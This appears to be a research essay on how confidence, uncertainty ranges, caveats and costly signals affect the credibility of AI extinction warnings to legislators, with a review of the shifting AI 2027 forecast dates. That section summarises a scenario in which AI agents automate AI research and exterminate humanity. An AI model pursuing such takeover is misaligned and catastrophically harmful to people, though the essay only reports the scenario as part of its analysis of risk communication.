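People rated confident advisers slightly more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but clearly less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). The researchers also measured influence, meaning how far people moved from their first guess toward the adviser's. If someone guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and changes to 160, the influence is 0.5. Accuracy had a large effect on influence, but confidence made no reliable difference. People rated overconfident advisers less credible than unconfident advisers who were equally wrong, but didn't follow them any less.

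Of the 377 people in the second experiment, some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (no reliable difference) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

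Without any information, people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate, whether it was right or wrong. They rated confident advisers only slightly more credible than unconfident ones (3.54 versus 3.20), so confidence influenced their guesses more than their ratings suggested. A legislator who says a speaker seemed a bit too sure may still have been persuaded.

When information cost a ticket, confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever paid for information, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Among people who never paid, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), but among those who did pay, there was no difference. People chose whether to pay, so this comparison does not prove that checking removes the effect of confidence.

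Checking a speaker's accuracy would take a legislator's office an afternoon of staff time, which is comparable to the lottery ticket in the experiment. On this evidence, a very confident warning might make the office less likely to check. But the photograph task had no rival adviser with a reason to expose mistakes, and AI policy has many. Industry lobbyists will tell a legislator about a campaigner's failed forecasts without the office having to look for them. Confidence therefore probably helps most in a first meeting and less after opponents have responded.

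### Sounding unsure and giving odds

Listeners react differently to an adviser who says "I'm not sure" than to one who says "there's a 57% chance", though both are expressing uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the two separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people forecast that day's basketball or baseball games using advice based on betting markets, and they earned more if they were right. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers simply said that the Chicago Cubs would win, others began the same forecast with "I am not sure, but", and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance.

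Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were not sure, but not for giving odds or ranges of possible scores. They often rated advisers who gave odds above those who simply named a winner. However, they liked predictions with the word "probably" less than flat predictions. When participants had to choose between an adviser who simply named a winner and one who gave approximate odds, more than 80% picked the one who gave odds. In their own forecasts, they followed uncertain advice as readily as certain advice.

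This suggests that listeners would respond better to "there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" than to "I'm not sure, but perhaps 10%", the form Hinton tends to use. However, everyone knows that ball games are uncertain, and a betting market provides solid grounds for the Cubs forecast of 57%. A 10% chance of extinction has no comparable basis, so a scientist who states it firmly will sound better but may also claim more knowledge than anyone has. The Cubs were also the likelier winner, whereas a scientist who warns of a 10% chance asks listeners to act on something that probably won't happen. In a laboratory version of the task, people preferred odds to flat predictions more strongly when the odds were higher, so the preference may be weaker at 10%.

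The evidence is mixed on whether thoughtful legislators would be less swayed by a highly confident speaker. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. By contrast, Price and Stone had found that people who enjoy hard thinking favored the extreme adviser more strongly than others did. The two studies measured different traits, so both results could be true. The newer study also found that advisers who make several forecasts can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one to the next, even when it is lower on average. This might help Hinton, who tends to be unsure about the 10% figure but firm that the risk exceeds 1%.

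### Why free words lose their value

The advisers in these experiments had no obvious reason to want a particular answer, but a campaigner wants something from a legislator, and a sensible legislator will allow for that. The standard analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which founded the study of cheap talk, or statements that the speaker loses nothing by making. In their model, a speaker knows something the listener doesn't, sends a message, and wants the listener to go further than the listener would if they had the same knowledge.

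Suppose that the danger from AI lies on a scale from 0 to 1 and that the legislator considers every value equally likely. The campaigner knows the true value. The legislator wants restrictions that match it exactly, and the campaigner wants them 0.1 stricter. If the legislator believed every report, a campaigner who knew the value was 0.5 would report 0.6. A legislator who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the campaigner will add more, and soon the legislator can learn nothing from the exact figures.

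Vaguer messages can still be believed. In this example, the campaigner can truthfully say "low" when the value is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator responds with the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A campaigner who knows that the value is 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. If the danger is greater than that, the campaigner prefers the response to "high", and if it is smaller, the response to "low", so the campaigner never gains by lying. With more than two messages, the campaigner would sometimes gain by lying. If the campaigner wanted restrictions 0.25 stricter than the legislator did, the legislator should ignore even these two words, because they would carry no information.

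In this model, the trouble arises because the campaigner and the legislators want different things, even if the campaigner is honest. Legislators who already share a campaigner's aims can therefore learn more from the same words than sceptical colleagues can. The model fits warnings of AI extinction imperfectly because it assumes that the speaker knows how great the danger is, and nobody does. It also assumes that listeners work out the speaker's incentives, while the experiments found that people presume confidence is justified until they learn otherwise. Real legislators are probably somewhere between these two.

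### How much is the word "certain" worth?

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how a legislator might respond when some speakers choose their words carefully and others always sound certain. The legislator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious. A careful speaker says "certain" with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it isn't, while a campaigner says "certain" either way. The legislator can't tell which kind of speaker they are hearing, but believes that 80% of speakers are careful.

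If the danger is serious, the chance of hearing "certain" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. If it isn't, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the new probability that the danger is serious:

(0.1 × 0.68) / (0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.28) = 0.068 / 0.320 ≈ 21%

If only 20% of speakers are careful, the two chances become 0.92 and 0.82, and the same formula gives about 11%, so the word hardly changes the legislator's belief. The formula also shows that using the word makes a speaker seem less likely to be careful, because campaigners use it far more often than careful speakers do.

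| Speakers who are careful | Belief that the danger is serious, after hearing "certain" | Chance that this speaker is careful, after hearing "certain" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 80% | 21% | 38% |
| 50% | 14% | 13% |
| 20% | 11% | 4% |

If every speaker were careful, hearing "certain" would raise the legislator's belief from 10% to 40%. If one speaker in five is a campaigner, who always sounds certain, it rises only to 21%. Campaigners therefore make the word less useful to speakers who save it for when they mean it. In the second row, the legislator at first thinks the speaker is 80% likely to be careful, but after one "certain" thinks the speaker is more likely than not to be a campaigner. The legislator may therefore become more worried about AI while trusting the speaker less.

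Hedging weakens the warning in this example too. Only careful speakers leave the word out, so a legislator who doesn't hear it knows that the speaker is careful, and lowers their estimate of the chance that the danger is serious to about 5%. A real legislator might not lower it that far, since campaigners can also learn to hedge. A way to show that they are careful would help a sincere speaker most. They could do something that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to do, or point to a record of being right about as often as they said they would be.

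### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

An expert can't build a track record on extinction itself, because nobody could confirm the prediction before the event or survive to confirm it afterwards. Even a forecast with a date and a number is hard to test. Suppose one expert gives a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe within three years, another gives 1%, and a legislator trusts them equally. If three years pass without a catastrophe, which the first expert considered 85% likely and the second 99% likely, the legislator's trust in the first should fall only from 50% to 46%. But people who warn of extinction also predict when AI will reach particular abilities, and a legislator can check those forecasts much sooner.

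The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI agents take over coding and AI research by 2027 and build ever smarter successors. In one ending, the successors wipe out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). JD Vance, the US vice president, mentioned the scenario in an interview in May 2025.

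The title *AI 2027* suggests more certainty than the scenario's writers had. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gave even odds, had already moved to 2028. The others had later medians, and readers might think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 70% chance that the event comes later.

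Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have revised their medians repeatedly since then. The figures below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its software engineers.

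| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Critics used the delays of 2025 to argue against the forecasts. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus wrote that national AI policy was responding to an idea that lacked sound analysis, and that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having believed it. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now effectively disproved, and that David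 Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the doomsayers' forecasts had been wrong. Both men already favoured light regulation, so the delays may have given them an argument rather than changed their minds. They are officials, not legislators, but legislators also hear from opponents who use missed dates this way.

Newspapers made the revision look larger than it was. HotNews.ro, drawing on the *Guardian*, reported that the forecast for superintelligence was now 2034, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. The AI Futures Project complained that journalists had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's, and treated 2027 as a confident prediction when the team had stressed its uncertainty several times. The complaint is fair. But hedging protected the witness in the car accident experiment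 because listeners heard it, and many people who heard of *AI 2027* probably saw the year in its title but never the caveats in its text.

The forecasts then moved back to earlier dates. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median date for AI able to replace the research staff moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system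 in 2027 somewhat below even. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their forecasts months sooner.

Revising a forecast every few months is not a sign of poor calibration, though a legislator could easily take it as one. A good forecaster changes the estimate when news arrives and cannot know beforehand which way the news will move it. Dates that always slipped later would be more suspect, but the team's have moved both ways. The November news is a better reason for doubt, because it surprised the team badly. Three months earlier, even under the fastest version of the team's model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by then was less than 4%. That forecast was too slow, whereas critics had accused the team of expecting progress to be too fast.

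The critics also made confident forecasts. Marcus wrote, without qualification, that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. If it does, he stands to lose more credibility than a sceptic who had called it unlikely. Lifland took much less risk in August, when he forecast a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. Hardly anything that happens this decade could prove that forecast wrong, so a legislator would learn little about Lifland's judgement by comparing it with events.

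Soares and Yudkowsky's central claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, contains no date. Opponents cannot use its timing against it, as they did with *AI 2027*, so its proponents can keep stating it with full confidence until superintelligence exists. A legislator who doubts the claim also has no early result to check, and has to judge it on the argument or on trust in the people who make it.

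## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Soares and Yudkowsky warn of AI extinction without caveats, while Hinton says that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. People who advise the public often fear that an admission like Hinton's will reduce trust in them. In experiments on the general public, trust fell only slightly when speakers expressed their uncertainty in numbers. It fell more when they said only that a figure could be wrong, that the evidence was poor or that experts disagreed. Most of these experiments concerned unemployment, Covid-19 or climate change. None involved legislators or AI extinction, so the findings apply only partly here.

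### Ranges and words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest read a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

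On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 when the caveat was a range and 3.51 when it was a sentence. The small drop with the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the sentence, from 4.55 to 4.19.

In later experiments, doubling or halving the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't make people see the number as uncertain at all, so a campaigner who says "around 10%" probably conveys no doubt. Another experiment used immigration figures, which are more divisive. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the caveats the same way as everyone else. That is mildly encouraging for a subject like AI, where listeners also start out with strong views.

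The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News site in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article, which said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the version they saw made no reliable difference to their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. However, these readers had chosen to take part, nearly three quarters of them were men, and they already thought highly of the statisticians.

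Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in any of the five experiments. A speaker who gives a range can expect not to lose trust, but probably won't gain any.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but had no reliable effect on trust in the people who produced it. Adding a sentence about the uncertainty slightly lowered both. The effects were similar in almost every country, except that the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

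A range may damage trust less than a vague caveat because it shows that the speaker knows how large the uncertainty is. Listeners who hear "it could be higher or lower" have to guess the size of the error. The people in the sports experiments who preferred an adviser's odds to "I'm not sure" may have reasoned the same way.

### When the evidence itself is weak

Besides giving a range for a number, a speaker can admit that the evidence behind it is poor. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on this with 6,489 people in the UK. In the first, participants read that an estimated 8 out of every 100 people who tested positive for Covid-19 would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Both additions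 lowered trust in the figure, and people said they would rely on it less in their own decisions and want the government to do the same.

In the second experiment, people who read that the evidence could be of high or low quality trusted the figure less than people who read nothing about quality. In the third experiment, people given the same message trusted the figure about as little as those who read that the quality was low. Giving a reason for the low quality made no clear difference. A "high quality" label raised trust only slightly, if at all, and didn't make people more willing to use the figure. Speakers therefore have more to lose by admitting that their evidence is weak than to gain by saying that it is strong.

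The table gives the average loss of trust in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.55 means that about 71% of the people who read no caveat trusted the number more than the average person who read one. For a loss of 0.15, the share is about 56%, close to the 50% that would mean no effect.

| What people read | Loss of trust in the number | Loss of trust in the source | Measured by |
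|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 (not reliable) | van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments |
| "It could be higher or lower" | 0.55 | 0.21 | van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments |
| A numerical range | 0.11 | no reliable loss | Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries |
| "It could be higher or lower" | 0.19 | 0.09 | Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries |
| Evidence uncertain because experts disagree | 0.24 | not measured | Schneider and colleagues, first experiment |
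| Evidence uncertain because data are lacking | 0.28 | not measured | Schneider and colleagues, first experiment |
| Evidence could be of high or low quality | 0.36 | not measured | Schneider and colleagues, second experiment |

An honest extinction estimate involves both kinds of doubt. Hinton's 10–20% looks like the harmless range in the top row. His remark that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate is closer to the bottom row, because listeners learn from it that the range has little basis.

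Listeners can reasonably trust a weak number less without trusting the speaker less. A legislator could ignore the 10% and still think Hinton honest. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (2024), admitting uncertainty may make a speaker seem to have more integrity but, at least to some people, less competence. In one earlier study it describes, 66% of participants thought a source more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers. For a scientist whose competence is well established, seeming more honest may outweigh seeming somewhat less competent, but the loss would hurt an unknown campaigner more.

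### Four kinds of uncertainty

Earlier studies of uncertainty often contradicted one another, partly because researchers used the word to mean different things. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) distinguish four kinds of uncertainty. The table lists their wording for each kind, an equivalent for AI, and the effects found in earlier experiments.

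| Kind of uncertainty | Wording in the experiment | Equivalent for AI extinction | Earlier findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement range | "somewhere between 5% and 22%" | "The risk is 10–20%" | mostly neutral or positive |
| Gap in knowledge | "much is still unknown" | "Nobody knows how to estimate this" | mixed |
| Science still developing | "future research may change this" | "My estimate may change as models improve" | few studies, but people find it acceptable |
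| Disagreement among experts | "some experts disagree" | "Hinton says 10–20% and Huang says 0%" | mostly negative |

Gustafson and Rice put these phrases into news articles about harm to farm workers from climate change, vibrating machinery or the labelling of genetically modified food, and gave each of 2,247 Americans one article. Most of the caveats made little difference. In the climate article, mentioning disagreement lowered belief in the harm by 0.20 standard deviations and the source's credibility by 0.25, compared with no caveat. In the food labelling article, no kind of uncertainty had a reliable effect.

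The same two researchers reviewed the wider literature in 2020 and concluded that disagreement is often received badly, ranges are mostly harmless, and gaps in knowledge can raise or lower trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian government researchers, draws on these conclusions. In an experiment on long Covid, a German scientist lost trust by saying that a result of 13% was "of limited significance". Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that this caveat was too strong because it almost cancelled the claim. Adding "nobody knows" to a 10% estimate could have the same effect.

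It isn't clear whether disagreement reduces trust more than other kinds of uncertainty do. Schneider and colleagues found that it reduced trust about as much as a lack of data did. But the disagreement in their experiment was a reason to doubt one statistic, whereas in Gustafson and Rice's article about farm workers, some scientists denied the harm altogether. The dispute over AI extinction looks more like the farm workers' case because prominent critics reject the danger itself.

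A speaker can choose whether to give a range, but has little control over whether legislators hear about disagreement, since Huang and other critics will bring it up. Leaving it out of a briefing may therefore only delay the loss of trust, and could look evasive later.

Experts who disagree about the odds of extinction can still agree about how much is unknown. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which experts were asked whether studies link aluminium to Alzheimer's disease. They seemed less credible when half of them said yes and half said no than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. By analogy, a legislator might take Hinton and a sceptic more seriously if both said "we can't rule this out" than if one predicted doom and the other dismissed it. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety did something similar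 by leaving out the odds.

Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which stronger agreement among experts raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. Since several heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement, a suspicious legislator might wonder what they stood to gain.

### When things turn out worse than forecast

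Admitting doubt may benefit a speaker only later, when a forecast proves wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that, in some experts' view, officials overstated their confidence during the pandemic and public trust fell when the evidence changed. To test this, researchers have to show people a forecast and then its result, which most studies of uncertainty don't do.

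Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested how 2,165 people in the UK reacted to uncertainty in estimates about a vaccine. They ran the study in December 2020, just as the first Covid-19 vaccines were arriving. Participants imagined being offered a new vaccine and read its maker's estimate of either how well it worked or how often it caused serious side effects. Some saw a single figure, some saw the same figure with a range, and some also read why nobody could be more exact. Later in the survey, they learned that the vaccine had done worse than the estimate, with a result at the bad end of the range. For example, serious side effects affected 6 people in 10,000 instead of the estimated 2.

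Adding the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine at first. The only drawback was that the longer explanation lowered how safe people thought the vaccine was by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. The result for side effects was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say the news was what they had expected.

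The benefit was modest. Bad news lowered willingness to have the vaccine by only 0.14 points on average, so there was only a small drop for the range to prevent. People who had seen the range mostly did not rate the vaccine as safer or more effective afterwards. The experiment also measured willingness to have the vaccine rather than trust in its maker.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux et al., 2022) measured trust in the speaker directly. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, trust in the representative fell, but it fell less among people who had heard an uncertain announcement. That announcement combined a range with an explanation and other caveats, so it is unclear which part helped.

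People who warn about AI face a different problem, because their forecasts look bad when things go well. Bird flu is a similar case. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls that in October 2005 public health experts generally saw around a 10% chance that the virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. A group of technology experts gave higher figures, probably because they noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed that the odds must be high. Fischhoff adds that the extensive press coverage never gave the probability. If the public thought that officials meant 70%, the officials looked alarmist when no pandemic came.

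A legislator who hears only that a scientist is terrified of AI could make the same mistake. The scientist can guard against it by saying "about 10%, so it probably won't happen, but the stakes are enormous". Campaigners may dislike how much this concedes, but the scientist can still defend it if several years pass without a disaster, provided the staffer who relays it includes the number.

### How voters judge an unsure politician

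A legislator who accepts a warning must eventually repeat it to voters, and may worry that admitting doubt will look weak. In *The Political Consequences of Communicating Uncertainty*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) tested this concern in three experiments on climate change.

In the first study, 1,814 American adults each saw four pairs of invented candidates and chose one from each pair. Each candidate was extremely or somewhat sure that global warming was happening, extremely or somewhat sure that it wasn't, or didn't know. Voters cared most about whether a candidate agreed with them, but they also preferred candidates who were about as certain as they were. Voters who were somewhat sure that warming was happening chose a somewhat sure candidate 66% of the time, an extremely sure one 55% of the time and one who didn't know 50% of the time. Voters who were extremely sure gave somewhat sure candidates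 11 points less support than extremely sure ones, and candidates who didn't know 30 points less.

Tingley and Tomz then worked out which position would win the most votes from the whole sample. "Somewhat sure that warming is happening" did about as well as every alternative or better, whatever the opponent said. The result depends on what voters already believe, and 75% of this sample thought the world was warming.

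Far fewer Americans are sure about AI. In the Public First poll, only 17% thought it almost certain to destroy humanity. If voters also prefer politicians who are about as sure as they are about AI, a legislator who declares extinction certain will suit a small minority. The campaigners who briefed that legislator may belong to that minority, and could be disappointed by a hedged speech that most voters would like better.

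The other two experiments used numbers. In one, 1,499 adults read one of four versions of a speech by a Democratic member of Congress who wanted tougher laws on fossil fuels. The politician was either "completely certain" that rising seas would flood coastal cities or "not certain" but put the odds at around 80%, and was either similarly certain or similarly doubtful that the laws would work. Across the whole sample, the fully certain version scored 54 out of 100 for likeability, and the other three scored within two points of that. Supporters of tougher laws liked the politician much better than opponents did, but within each group the four versions scored about the same.

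The remaining experiment included a politician who had recently switched from opposing such laws to supporting them. Voters liked this politician much better when the speech explained that the science had changed, even if it put the chance that humans were causing warming at only 80%. A legislator who starts to support restricting AI could use the same explanation. But the experiment only compared this explanation with giving no reason, so a different reason might have worked just as well.

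None of this shows that voters would accept doubt at the level common in AI warnings. The speeches called 80% a good or high chance, and a politician who cites a 10% risk can't describe that risk the same way. Tingley and Tomz suggested testing other levels to find where voters begin to object.

Opponents can also use a speaker's caveat in their own arguments. Tingley and Tomz examined quotations from 163 members of Congress who had denied or questioned climate change. In 58% of the quotations about whether warming was real or man-made, the member acknowledged uncertainty rather than claiming to be sure. Dave Camp, a Michigan Republican, said there was "a great deal of uncertainty" in the evidence. Opponents of an AI bill could just as easily quote a speaker who said "nobody really knows."

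### From unemployment figures to extinction

Most of these experiments used quantities that somebody had measured or could measure. A statistics office can narrow its range for unemployment by surveying more people, but Hinton can't narrow his 10–20% estimate that way because it is a judgement about something that has never happened. Fischhoff argues that decision-makers still need such judgements in numbers, but also need to know how far to trust the people who make them. Weather forecasters' stated chances of rain are well calibrated, whereas foreign policy experts have generally been overconfident, and nobody can yet say which group AI experts resemble.

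Listeners may not notice the difference on their own, since the people who ignored the width of a range were evidently not examining it closely. Kerr and colleagues also asked 2,309 people in the UK about either the past week's average daily Covid-19 deaths (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). People trusted the forecast as much as the current figure, and including the range didn't reliably reduce trust in either. This suggests that people don't distrust a figure just because it is a forecast. However, a one-week forecast during an epidemic can draw on plenty of data about recent deaths, while a forecast of extinction has no such data. Once a staffer or an opponent points that out, the experiments on weak evidence become the better guide to how legislators will respond.

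The speaker's motives could matter too. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study of an acne medicine's side effects, in which giving a range made the messenger less credible than giving a single figure. A narrow range didn't reduce credibility when it came from a local clinician, but it did when it came from a drug company. AI executives who warn about their own products may be in the drug company's position, and the ranges they give are usually wide.

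Doubt can also reduce action without affecting trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less inclined to wear glasses to protect against Covid-19 after reading how uncertain the benefit was. The doubt in these trials, as in the vaccine experiments, was about whether a protective measure worked, whereas the doubt in an extinction warning is mainly about the danger, so the effect could be different. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* (2025) cites older research in which admitting uncertainty about a threat sometimes made the source more credible.

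The few studies that combine an uncertain danger with a request to act have mixed results. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, when Canadians read about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water that experts disagreed about, they trusted the government marginally more if it called the situation a potential risk and recommended precautions. In an experiment closer to an AI warning, cited by Stedtnitz and colleagues, people were less willing to take environmental action after reading a range for the probability of extreme weather than after reading a single figure. People's expectations of science may explain part of this. In another climate experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, ranges led to stronger intentions to act among people who had first read that debate and uncertainty are a normal part of science than among those who had read that science seeks absolute truth.

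## What makes a warning seem sincere?

A warning with well-worded ranges and caveats can still fail if the listener doubts that the speaker believes it. In September 2026 a reporter asked Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, about AI insiders who feared their own products. Scott replied that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family", according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). He was judging the warning by the speakers' conduct. In experiments about climate scientists and solar panel campaigners, ordinary people also judged advocates by their conduct, and were more willing to follow those who acted on their own advice. None of these experiments involved legislators or extinction, and they deal with whether a speaker believes a claim, not whether the claim is true.

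### How an act can show belief

Eating a wild mushroom is better evidence that someone thinks it is safe than saying so. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to explain why actions can persuade people when words can't. A person who is right that the mushroom is safe benefits from eating it, but a person who knows it isn't could be badly hurt. Economists call such an action a costly signal, meaning that it is worthwhile for a sincere speaker but not for an insincere one. Cheap talk lacks this property because a liar can say anything an honest person can.

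Suppose an employee of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, and considers resigning so that more people will listen, though this would mean giving up shares. A sincere employee would give up as much as $1.5 million to reach those people. An insincere one wants only fame and speaking fees, and expects them to be worth $300,000.

| Value of the shares | Sincere employee | Insincere employee | What a resignation tells a legislator |
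|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | resigns | resigns | nothing about sincerity |
| $1 million | resigns | stays | the employee is sincere |
| $2 million | stays | stays | nobody resigns |

The resignation is informative only if the shares are worth between $300,000 and $1.5 million. A legislator therefore needs some idea of what the speaker gave up and what they stood to gain. The last row also shows why staying in a job doesn't prove insincerity.

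Real employees differ in what they want, so resigning rarely separates the sincere from the insincere perfectly. Suppose 100 employees issue warnings and 50 are sincere. If 30 of the sincere employees and 5 of the others resign, a legislator who meets someone who resigned can be about 86% sure (30 out of 35) that the person is sincere. For someone who stayed, the figure is about 31% (20 out of 65).

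Even proof of sincerity may not change a legislator's view of the danger much. Suppose half of all AI researchers would fear extinction if the danger were serious, and a quarter would fear it even if it weren't. A legislator who starts out 10% sure that the danger is serious, and learns that a randomly chosen researcher sincerely fears it, should become about 18% sure (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.225)). One resignation should raise that estimate by less, because people who resign in fear are not randomly chosen. At companies with thousands of staff, a few would probably do so even if the danger were small.

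### Advocates who take their own advice

Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign that promoted home solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer ambassador who encouraged neighbours to take part. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the scheme themselves, and those who did recruited 38% more residents than those who didn't.

More enthusiastic ambassadors may have been more likely to buy panels and may also have worked harder. To account for this, the researchers used roof shade, which ruled out panels for some ambassadors but has nothing to do with enthusiasm. The advantage remained, at about 27 extra installations per town, but with so few towns the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 10 to 45.

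The researchers then ran experiments online. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to install solar panels. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had panels and 3.97 if not. In the second, 399 people also imagined overhearing the ambassador praise or doubt solar power in private. The average was 5.20 if they overheard praise and 2.40 if they overheard doubt, while the ambassador's own panels now made only a small difference (4.00 against 3.60). People even responded better to an ambassador without panels who privately praised solar power than to one with panels who privately doubted it. Most of the panels' influence evidently came from what they revealed about the ambassador's beliefs.

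This may help to explain the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In his most quoted line, he reported that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". For a legislator, hearing this is a little like overhearing the ambassador in the experiment. But the participants knew what the ambassador thought, whereas a legislator has to trust Coxon's account or the colleagues who confirmed it.

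Attitudes to laws are more relevant to a legislator's work than solar panels are. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When an audience member asked about energy use at home, the researcher described either a modest house with a low bill or a large house with a high one. The researcher's credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one, on a scale from −1 to +1.

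Part of that gap arises because one of the six credibility items asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched the advice, and the story had just made the answer obvious. Support for the policies is a cleaner measure, and the researcher's large house affected it much less. Support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale for five of the policies, and not reliably lower for renewable energy, the most popular.

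Speakers can also regain credibility by changing their behavior. In a second study with 1,772 people, a researcher who had cut back on flying or on heating a large house was about as credible as one with a low carbon footprint. By analogy, listeners may find former AI engineers credible even though they helped build the systems they now fear.

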